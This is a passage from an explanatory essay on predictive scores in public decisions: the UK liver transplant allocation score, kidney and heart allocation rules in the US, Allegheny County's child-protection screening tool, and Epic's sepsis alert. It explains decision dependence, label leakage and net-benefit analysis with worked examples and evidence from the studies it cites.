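Younger people had waited longer even under the old system. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that patients aged 26 to 39 used to expect to wait 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and that the gap between younger and older patients had since grown to 156 days. Sarah Meredith, aged 31, needed a liver because of a complication of cystic fibrosis and had been on the list for two years. Narayanan and colleagues, citing a Financial Times investigation, recount that she found out about the algorithm by accident and learned that doctors could not override it and patients had no right of appeal. The health service repeatedly told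 her, they write, that she would not understand it.

In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group had warned that a five-year cap "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger people. The developers had chosen five years because they had no data for longer periods.

### Patients with liver cancer

The score also disadvantaged people with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver, for a different reason. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasts that made little medical sense. If two patients were alike except that one had cancer, the model predicted that the one with cancer would survive longer without a transplant. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, and for roughly the first three years of the scheme, patients with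 cancer rarely received livers through it.

NHSBT had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, each from its own set of records. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in those records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each set of coefficients could look reasonable by itself, and the error became visible only when somebody ran the same patient through both models.

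Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), clinicians in Leeds and London, defended the score in a letter, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, which was not an official reply. According to a reader's comment below Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, that these patients do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The first two points are reasons to rank some cancer patients lower, but they do not explain why a tumour should lengthen a patient's predicted life without treatment.

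NHSBT updated the model's estimates in October 2022. In April 2025, seven patient groups were still asking whether the change had worked for people with cancer, in a joint statement published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). (PSC, or primary sclerosing cholangitis, is a disease of the bile ducts that often begins before the age of 40.)

### The case for a short horizon

Longer-term forecasts are less reliable. A 20-year survival estimate must be based on people who had transplants 20 years ago, with the surgery and drugs of the time. But an uncertain forecast still contains information, and a five-year limit gives no weight to survival after the fifth year. In the example, Brian can expect three more years after year five. Aisha's forecast is 20, and slightly more than four would be enough for Aisha to gain more than Brian, so the forecast could be almost five times too high without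 changing the result.

A better argument for the limit is that Aisha can wait longer. Suppose whoever misses this liver may get another. Treating Brian first gives an expected total gain of 7 years plus 23 times Aisha's chance of getting a liver within two years. Treating Aisha first gives 23 years plus 7 times Brian's chance of getting one within a year. If those chances are 90% for Aisha and 60% for Brian, the total is 27.7 years with Brian first and 27.2 with Aisha first. If Aisha's chance is only 80%, treating Brian first gives 25.4 years, so Aisha should go first. A score that favours urgency can therefore save more years overall, provided the patients who are passed over get a liver in time and stay well enough to use it. The Transplant Benefit Score does not calculate those chances. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told BBC News that younger patients deteriorate while they wait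 and that some die.

In reply to the criticism, NHSBT's chief nurse, Olive McGowan, told the BBC that the service must prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to those most in need. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, added that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another. McGowan was defending a narrower goal than the one NHSBT had announced, which also included years of life gained. A five-year score suits her goal much better than the announced one.

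The evidence that the scheme prevents deaths is encouraging but limited. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which allocation by benefit led to fewer deaths on the list and more years of life than the old regional system. In practice, NHSBT found that between 6% and 12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before 2018. Survival one year after transplant did not change significantly. The pandemic disrupted several of those years, and the country moved from regional to national sharing on the same day that it adopted the score. Nobody can therefore tell from these figures how much the score contributed, still less whether a ten-year score would have done worse.

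### The review

NHSBT reviewed the scheme in 2025. The patient groups asked it to count more than five years of survival, to publish the calculation for peer review and to include quality of life, which a survival score does not measure. One patient recalled that by the second year of waiting they were too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa.

The draft report proposed broader changes than a longer time horizon. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response of 29 September 2025, lists the main ones: a simpler score based on need, with measures beyond the risk of death; no use of age as an unadjusted variable; extra points for some diagnoses; a public tool for patients to work out their own scores; and an immediate right of appeal. Basing the score on need would remove the forecast of survival after transplant, which had done little to separate patients. That change alone would not help younger people,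 because the age gap comes mainly from the forecast of survival without a transplant, so the recommendation on age matters more to them.

The policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked most patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. In November, NHSBT's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that its statisticians were examining the effect of the recommendations. *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025) then announced that the committee had finished and that implementation would follow. PSC Support had reason to be impatient, because earlier changes that everyone had agreed on had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

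### A kidney score that might reward neglect

In May 2023 NHSBT stopped hospital inpatient status from affecting the scores of patients without cancer. Doctors decide whom to admit, so if admission raises a patient's score, a hospital can move that patient up the list by admitting them.

Any score that subtracts survival without treatment from survival with it has a related weakness, because a patient can score higher by having worse prospects without treatment. Americans debated this weakness when the national transplant network put forward Life Years From Transplant (LYFT), a score for allocating kidneys, for public discussion in 2007 and 2008. *Calculating Life Years from Transplant* (2008), by Wolfe, McCullough and colleagues, sets out the method. LYFT had no five-year limit. It counted a year with a working transplant as one year and a year on dialysis, in which a machine does the work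 of the kidneys, as 0.8 of a year.

A patient who would live 15 years with a transplant or 8 years on dialysis scores 15 − (0.8 × 8), or 8.6. Critics worried that such a formula could reward people for neglecting their kidneys. If neglect cut the 8 years to 6 and left the 15 unchanged, the score would rise to 10.2. However, neglect would probably damage the heart and blood vessels too. If it also cut survival after a transplant from 15 years to 13, the score would fall to 8.2. Neglect raises the score only if, for each year it takes from life on dialysis, it shortens life after a transplant by less than 0.8 years. Few patients would know their own figures well enough to exploit this, and fewer still would want to risk their health to do so.

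The network dropped LYFT mainly for other reasons. Counting all future years favours the young as strongly as the British limit disadvantages them, and older patients and their doctors objected. American law restricts age discrimination in federally funded programmes. Doctors also found the formula hard to explain and doubted its forecasts for individuals. The replacement rules, in force since December 2014, give priority for the best 20% of kidneys to the 20% of candidates with the longest expected survival after transplant. That forecast uses age, time on dialysis, diabetes and previous transplants. It does not estimate survival without a transplant, which LYFT subtracted, so the particular incentive that worried critics disappeared.

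The delay also did harm. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the whole process described in the book *Voices in the Code* took a decade, and a far worse system stayed in use during that time.

### How hospitals responded to new heart rules

Since the network never used LYFT, nobody can check whether patients would have responded to it. There is better evidence about hospitals. On 18 October 2018 the network replaced its three urgency tiers for adult heart patients with six. The old top tier had become crowded, and the sickest people in it were dying before a heart arrived. The new tiers depend heavily on what treatment a patient is having:

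- The first tier includes patients on ECMO, a machine that pumps and oxygenates the blood outside the body.
- The second includes patients with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a temporary device that doctors thread into the main artery to ease the heart's work.
- Patients on intravenous heart drugs usually qualify for the third or fourth tier.
- Stable patients with a long-term implanted pump are normally in the fourth.

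A doctor who switches a patient from drugs to a balloon pump can therefore move that patient up the list. The network tried to prevent abuse by requiring measurements showing that the heart was not pumping enough blood to the body.

In *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation Policy* (2020), Parker, Chung and colleagues compared about 1,600 patients who joined the waiting list between December 2018 and April 2019 with about 1,600 who had joined in the same months a year earlier. They also worked out which tier each of the earlier patients would have entered under the new policy.

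| Patients joining the list | Change in share, percentage points |
|---|---|
| On ECMO | +1.2 |
| With a balloon pump | +4 |
| By special exception | +12 |
| On high-dose heart drugs | −3 |
| On low-dose heart drugs | −18 |
| In the second tier, compared with expectation | +14 |

The shift was larger among people who received hearts. Huckaby and colleagues (2020) found that the share with a balloon pump rose from about 7% to about 25%. Much of that increase would have happened even if doctors had not changed any treatments, because the new rules sent more hearts to people who had pumps. Parker and colleagues' figures are better evidence of changed behaviour because they describe patients when they joined the list.

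Even those figures do not prove that hospitals were gaming the rules. Doctors may have listed sicker people because they now had a realistic chance of a heart. Surgeons had also learned to insert balloon pumps through the armpit, which let patients walk. Shorter waits in the upper tiers made temporary pumps more suitable as well. They make little sense for someone who faces months of waiting, but for a wait of a week or two they can spare the patient major surgery to implant a long-term pump. Many of the exceptions were probably for patients whose conditions fitted none of the new categories.

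Treatment habits rarely shift so much in a few months, so the new rules are still by far the most likely cause, whatever the doctors' motives. Comparing the same season in both years also rules out some other explanations. To tell gaming from good medicine, researchers would need to know whether the new pump patients were as ill as earlier ones, and whether doctors also used more pumps in similar patients who were not candidates for a transplant. In early results, Goff and colleagues (2020) found that survival six months after transplant was about the same as under the old rules.

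The heart evidence offers limited support for the fear about kidneys. Heart transplant professionals know the rules in detail and can change a patient's tier with a treatment they consider justifiable, whereas a kidney patient would have had to harm themselves for an uncertain gain. But the balloon pump did stop being a dependable sign of urgency once using one raised a patient's priority, much as the adversarial form of Goodhart's law would predict. In 2023 the network's board tightened the second tier, so hospitals must normally show that drugs have failed or are unsuitable before a balloon pump qualifies a patient for it.

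## Child-protection screening and data shaped by past decisions

Decision dependence, which may distort survival forecasts for liver patients, also affects child protection. Agencies visit the families they are most worried about, and the visits change what happens to the children.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The county describes it as the first tool of its kind in child welfare, and several teams of researchers have studied it.

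### From the call to the score

The tool helps staff on the county's child-protection hotline. State law requires an investigation when a caller reports physical or sexual abuse. For other reports, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). These discretionary reports made up about 82% of the total after the county introduced the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

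A screener listens to the caller and can look up hundreds of facts about everyone involved, including earlier reports, public benefits, criminal records and mental health care. The tool condenses such records into a score from 1 to 20. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe the original version, which contained two models. One predicted whether the child would enter foster care, and the other whether somebody would report the child again. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. A score of 18 or more from the foster-care model triggered a "mandatory" investigation, but the screener could decide against investigating if a supervisor approved.

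The county introduced a second version of the tool in December 2018. Benavides Prado (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, lists changes to the targets, the inputs and the county's policy. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) says the tool predicts later foster-care placement.

Placement is a decision by the authorities, so it can differ from harm to the child. The two are still related, and Coston and colleagues cite research in which children with high placement scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury. But many children at risk need help without being removed from home. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, found cases that screeners treated as high-risk but a model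 predicting placement missed. They warn that if an agency investigated only likely placements, it would neglect such children and families would come to see it as an adversary.

### How help can make a family look safe

Even with a direct measure of harm, the records would still have a problem. Let X be what the records contain about a family when the call arrives. Let D be 1 if the agency investigates and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the child comes to serious harm in the next two years. Each child has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with an investigation and Y(0) without one, but only one of them happens.

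A model trained in the usual way estimates

E[Y | X]

This is the average outcome for families with the same records, given whatever the agency did about them. Coston and colleagues describe the screener's task as judging the danger to a child "if no further action is taken", which is a different quantity:

E[Y(0) | X]

The usual estimate mixes families that got help with families that did not:

E[Y | X] = P(D=1 | X) · E[Y(1) | X, D=1] + P(D=0 | X) · E[Y(0) | X, D=0]

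If investigations protect children, the families that the agency investigates most often will look safer in the records than they would be without it.

Suppose an agency receives calls each year about two groups of 1,000 children and has enough staff to investigate only 1,000 of the children. Those in the first group have a parent who recently relapsed into drug use, and those in the second often miss school. In the past, screeners sent most investigators to the relapse group.

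| | Parent relapsed | Child misses school |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed if nobody intervenes | 40% | 20% |
| Harmed after an investigation and services | 10% | 10% |
| Share investigated in the past | 90% | 10% |
| Harmed, according to the records | 13% | 19% |

The 13% comes from 900 investigated children, of whom 90 came to harm, and 100 who were not investigated, of whom 40 did. A model trained on these records correctly estimates that 13% of children whose parent has relapsed and 19% of children who miss school came to harm, so it ranks the children who miss school higher. If the agency follows the ranking, it investigates all of them and screens out every child whose parent has relapsed. The number of children harmed rises from 320 a year to 500. If the agency had instead ranked children by their risk without intervention, it would have investigated the whole relapse group, and the number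 would have fallen to 300.

A model can also overestimate risk. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, note that a model trained on older records will do this if the agency then introduces an effective service. They recommend predicting the outcome under each available decision, which is more reliable when policy changes.

Analysts can estimate E[Y(0) | X] from the families that the agency left alone, but only if three conditions hold:

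- Consistency: the outcome recorded for a family without an investigation really is Y(0). This fails if the family got similar help from somewhere else, or if investigating one family changes what happens to another.
- No unrecorded confounding: among families with the same X, those the agency left alone would have fared, on average, as the investigated ones would have without an investigation.
- Positivity: for every X, the agency left some families alone, so P(D=0 | X) is greater than zero.

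Under these conditions,

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, D=0] = E[Y | X, D=0]

The first equality follows from the absence of unrecorded confounding, and the second follows from consistency. Positivity ensures that there are families to average over. In the example, 40 of the 100 relapse cases without an investigation ended in harm, which gives the correct 40%.

Child-protection records can violate all three conditions. Much of what callers tell screeners never enters the database. Suppose screeners left those 100 families alone because callers said a sober grandmother had moved in, and 12 of the children came to harm. The estimate for the whole relapse group would then be 12%, below the 20% for children who miss school, and the model would again rank the families without a grandmother too low. Some agencies also send a family visitor or offer voluntary services to families they screen out, which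 undermines consistency. Positivity fails for reports of physical or sexual abuse in Pennsylvania because the county must investigate all of them, so no amount of its data can show what would have happened to those children without an investigation.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Decision dependence is easy to confuse with selective labels, a problem in which a decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have come to court. Selective labels leave gaps in the data that an analyst can see. In the relapse example, every child has a recorded outcome, so the data look complete, and both people who build models and language models can easily overlook decision dependence.

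Foster-care placement involves both problems. The county cannot remove a child without first investigating, so when a screener closes a call, nobody learns whether an investigator would have found grounds for removal. The child can still enter foster care after a later call, so the outcome also depends on later decisions. A list of questions and answers from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2018) described the placement score as the chance of placement within two years "if the referral is screened-in". In the notation above, that is a forecast of Y(1), with placement as the outcome. If a visit and some practical help would protect a child in serious danger, the child should have a low score on that measure, even though the screener has good reason to send someone.

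Once an agency uses a model, the model also changes the data used to train the next one. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss a model of pneumonia deaths, based on a study in Pittsburgh. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to turn away patients it rated low-risk, asthma patients would have lost that care and more of them would have died.

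Something similar would happen in the invented agency. After a year of following the first model, its records would show harm to 40% of the relapse group and 10% of the children who miss school. If the agency trained a new model on that year alone, it would send all its investigators back to the relapse group. A year later the records would show 10% and 20%, and the next model would reverse the ranking again. The number of harmed children would alternate between 500 and 300 a year, even though each model fit its training data perfectly.

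When the model predicts placement, the error can reinforce itself instead. A high score leads to an investigation, which makes removal possible, and each removal then appears to confirm the score. Zezulka and Genin consider self-fulfilling predictions of high risk harder to detect than self-defeating predictions of low risk, because the results show no sign of a mistake.

### Workers with a score and workers without one

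A randomised trial avoids much of this difficulty, because chance decides whether workers see the algorithm's score for a family. In *Better Together?*, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report a trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For some families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 based on the predicted chance of removal from home within two years. For the others, the software hid the score. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

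The score summarised past records and did not account for the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Workers were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which the child-protection agency had no part in creating. Children whose teams had the score averaged 0.13 later hospital visits for injury, compared with 0.17 for the others, a reduction of 21%. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), so this result is only suggestive. An index combining six types of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had the score (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six types before the trial, but not the method of combining them. The share of children in the worst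 1% of the index was 60% lower, but they had not planned that comparison in advance.

The teams achieved this while investigating about 30% of families, the same share as without the score. They did not investigate high-scoring children more often, but chose different families within each range of scores. The children they screened out came to less harm afterwards when the team had the score, so the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had used it, compared with 6% when the team had not.

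In their meeting notes, teams that had the score wrote more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score helped by saving workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which let them concentrate on what was new. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so workers may also have considered whether another visit would do any good. That depends on Y(1) − Y(0), which the score did not estimate.

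The results for different groups are less certain. The score appeared to help girls, and Black, Hispanic and low-income children, more than others. It roughly halved the differences in harm between groups, but those reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to an error in their use of statistical software. Allegheny County's 2023 summary of the evidence lists a 56% reduction in the Colorado hospital disparities as significant, which the corrected analysis does not support.

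The trial also found that when teams could not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. When teams could see it, the rates were about the same. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and this comparison involved groups as small as 23, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The law did not allow a third arm in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated one by supposing that the agency investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that a visit had not helped the children whom workers investigated but the algorithm would have passed over. Even so, under realistic assumptions about how much a visit helps, workers with the score did slightly better than the simulated algorithm, although the difference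 was within the margin of error. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score used more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer of the children were reported again. The trial found no evidence of wider racial disparities. Later reports are a weaker measure than hospital visits, because a child who has moved into foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the referral.

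Allegheny has no such trial. Researchers at Stanford University compared about 31,000 children reported before the county introduced the tool with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. Screeners investigated more high-scoring children and fewer low-scoring ones, removals from home fell, and the gap in investigations between Black and white children shrank by about a third. But the later period included the pandemic, and the county had also changed other policies. The share of investigated families for whom the county opened a case fell by 20% where screeners used the tool, but it also fell by 18% among reports of abuse, where they did not use it, so the county attributes that decline to its other changes. Fogliato and colleagues, who studied the tool's first 17 months, found no significant change in racial or economic disparities.

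### When people overrule the algorithm

Research on bail has produced much larger estimates of what algorithms could achieve. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on arrests in New York City and simulated release decisions based on its ranking. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with as many people jailed as under the judges, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk that judges were asked to consider under New York law.

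Selective labels complicated the comparison, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. The simulation assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. That may be wrong, since judges see things that the records omit, such as whether relatives have come to court. To check, the researchers took advantage of courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, because they knew those defendants' outcomes, and let the algorithm jail the riskiest until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. The algorithm still did better than the stricter judges. The check works only if both sets of judges saw similar defendants and were about equally good at spotting risks missing from the records.

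The simulation also assumed that judges would do what the algorithm recommended. Fogliato and colleagues note that courts using such tools have rarely seen the large reductions in jailing that simulations predicted, mostly because judges follow the recommendations unevenly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

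A software fault revealed that Allegheny's screeners had a better record. For part of the tool's early use, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the scores could omit parts of a family's history. In an earlier paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the same team (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. Screeners investigated 66% of all calls that the tool marked as mandatory to investigate, but 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

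Fogliato and colleagues point out that the fault did not affect families at random, so screeners may have been responding to features that would have led to an investigation anyway. Their fuller analysis also found that screeners had a slight tendency to go along with the tool when disagreeing required a supervisor's approval. "Receiving services" is another decision by the same agency, whose staff may share the screeners' assumptions.

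The difference between screeners and judges may come from the kind of error involved. Screeners had heard the call and could open the family's file to see the history that the faulty score had missed. A judge who doubts a forecast usually has no comparable way to check it. The Allegheny result is good evidence that people can catch missing data, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a correctly calculated score.

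Workers may also disregard scores for poor reasons. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too heavily on history and did not account for context, and they seldom changed their decisions. That criticism is often fair, but workers could use it to dismiss any score they dislike.

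### Objections and the county's replies

Critics also object to the values built into the tool. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that it exposes poor families to more scrutiny, because the county holds records on people who use public services but not on those who pay privately for therapy or addiction treatment. Screeners could consult many of the same records before the tool existed, so abandoning it would not remove this bias, but the score applies the bias to every call.

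Gerchick and colleagues (2023), a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argued in *The Devil is in the Details* that the developers had made policy choices and presented them as technical ones when they decided what to predict, which records to count and how to combine the scores of several children. For example, a past stay in the county jail can count against a family however long ago it was. Using the highest score in a household also makes large families more likely to receive a high score. If each child had an independent 10% chance of scoring 19 or 20, a family with three children would have a 27% chance of receiving such a score, compared with 10% for a family with one child. The real difference is smaller because siblings' scores tend to be similar.

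Families have had little chance to challenge their scores. The Associated Press (AP) reported in 2022 that the county did not tell families or their lawyers the scores. In 2023 the AP reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova cite research by Brown and colleagues, who found that affected communities' comfort with such tools depended partly on whether and how staff shared the risk information. It also depended partly on a general distrust of the child-welfare system, which changing the software would not fix.

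The county replies that the score supports professional judgment and does not replace it. It also cites an ethical review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. The three evaluations in the county's 2023 summary all reported smaller racial disparities. These replies address the charge that the tool makes decisions worse, but they do not settle whether old records should count against a family indefinitely or whether parents should be able to see their score. The argument from accuracy also depends on what the tool predicts accurately.

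Oregon dropped its child-welfare algorithm in 2022, while counties in Colorado and California have adopted tools similar to Allegheny's. In October 2026, Allegheny County still described its tool as being in use. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". Another version of the same page described it as predicting "future involvement in child welfare", and the 2019 documentation named foster-care placement as the target. Unless the county has changed the model since then, the score predicts what the authorities will do, and a parent who reads the current description will mistake it for a forecast of harm.

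## Sepsis alerts: when an accurate score does not help the clinician

Allegheny's designers chose to predict a decision by the authorities. A medical score can also predict doctors' decisions by accident, because a patient's record contains what doctors have ordered as well as how ill the patient is. Researchers found this problem in a widely used sepsis warning system.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It causes up to 20% of deaths worldwide, according to *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite research that links each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality. If that increase is relative,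 a three-hour delay would raise a patient's risk of dying from 15% to about 17%. But early sepsis is hard to recognise, because fever, a racing heart and confusion have many other causes.

Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of American hospitals, offers the Epic Sepsis Model. The original version is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts from the record into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

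### The Michigan evaluation

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before outsiders tested it thoroughly. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted only scores from before a patient met the definition of sepsis. Their published totals give this table for a threshold of 6:

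| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of patients but found only 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it used a different definition of sepsis from the one that matters to patients.

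The researchers also found that of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* defines timely as before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Clinicians had treated the other 660 patients in time without help from the model.

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning that a hospital should do first. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports the company's view that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team willing to assess many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above two thirds. It could not have improved the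 AUC, which covers all thresholds.

Epic also argued, more convincingly, that the model exists to catch patients who are hard to recognise, and that in real use it would probably have identified the 183 "who otherwise might have been missed". Counting those patients is a fairer test than counting all cases, although late antibiotics do not prove that nobody suspected sepsis. Staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients for each of the 183. If each of the 183 had a 15% risk of dying and the alert brought treatment forward by three hours, there would have been about three fewer deaths in ten months, based on the 4% figure.

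The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A large university hospital may therefore have been an unfavourable place to test it.

### Alerts that follow the doctor

An alert can be correct but useless to the clinician. Suppose a patient called Grace develops a fever after surgery. At 2:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. At 2:15 the software recalculates Grace's score, the antibiotic order pushes it over the threshold, and a nurse receives an alert. At 3:00 a blood test shows that Grace's kidneys are failing, and she meets the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluator who accepts any alert before 3:00 will count this one as 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor had ordered treatment before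 it arrived.

Researchers call it label leakage when an input gives away the answer the model is supposed to predict. The original Epic model used antibiotics as an input. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after clinicians had begun to act. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. Their signs that somebody suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test of lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

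| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before the first order, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as if the hospital had picked patients at random. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests that the model's scores may have reflected what doctors already suspected.

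Leakage probably explains only part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, which suggests that predicting earlier, with less information, accounts for much of the drop. The method may also exaggerate the drop. The researchers judged each stay by its highest score, and a longer stay gives the score more chances to reach a high value. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, whereas half of those with sepsis met the definition within 5 hours.

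The first order may also be too strict a cut-off. A lactate test is not a treatment, so an alert that comes after one could still lead to earlier antibiotics. When the researchers counted scores up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC rose to 0.55, which is still poor.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic replied that organisations using the same model with different workflows had published evidence of benefits to patients. The company had earlier pointed to a randomised project at MetroHealth in Cleveland, covered in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Emergency doctors and pharmacists there received the warnings, with the aim of giving antibiotics sooner. But Kamran and colleagues cite Burgin and colleagues, who found that the model did not speed up antibiotics. Who receives the alert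 may matter, because a pharmacist can speed up an order that a doctor has already placed. The alert could therefore save time even if the doctor learns nothing new from it.

### What a false alarm costs

AUC cannot tell a hospital whether finding 843 cases is worth 6,128 false alarms. Decision-curve analysis can, once someone says how likely sepsis must be before it is worth acting. Call that probability t. At exactly t, a clinician is indifferent between acting and waiting, so the expected benefit of acting on a true case equals the expected cost of acting on a false one:

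t × benefit = (1 − t) × cost

The cost of one false alarm is therefore t/(1 − t) times the benefit of finding one case. Subtracting the false alarms at that rate, for n patients with TP true positives and FP false positives, gives the net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

A clinician who would act at a 10% chance of sepsis accepts nine false alarms for each case found. For the Michigan alert, the net benefit is then

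843/38,455 − (6,128/38,455) × 0.1/0.9 = 0.0219 − 0.0177 = 0.0042

This is as good as finding about 4 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms at all. If the clinician would act only at 20%, each false alarm costs a quarter of the benefit of finding a case:

843/38,455 − (6,128/38,455) × 0.2/0.8 = 0.0219 − 0.0398 = −0.0179

At that value, the hospital would do better to switch the alert off. A full analysis also includes the option of having staff check every patient without using the model. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 patients.

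| t | False alarms accepted per case found | Use the alert | Check everyone | Check nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 13.5 | 17.2 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.2 | −37.4 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −17.9 | −167.0 | 0 |

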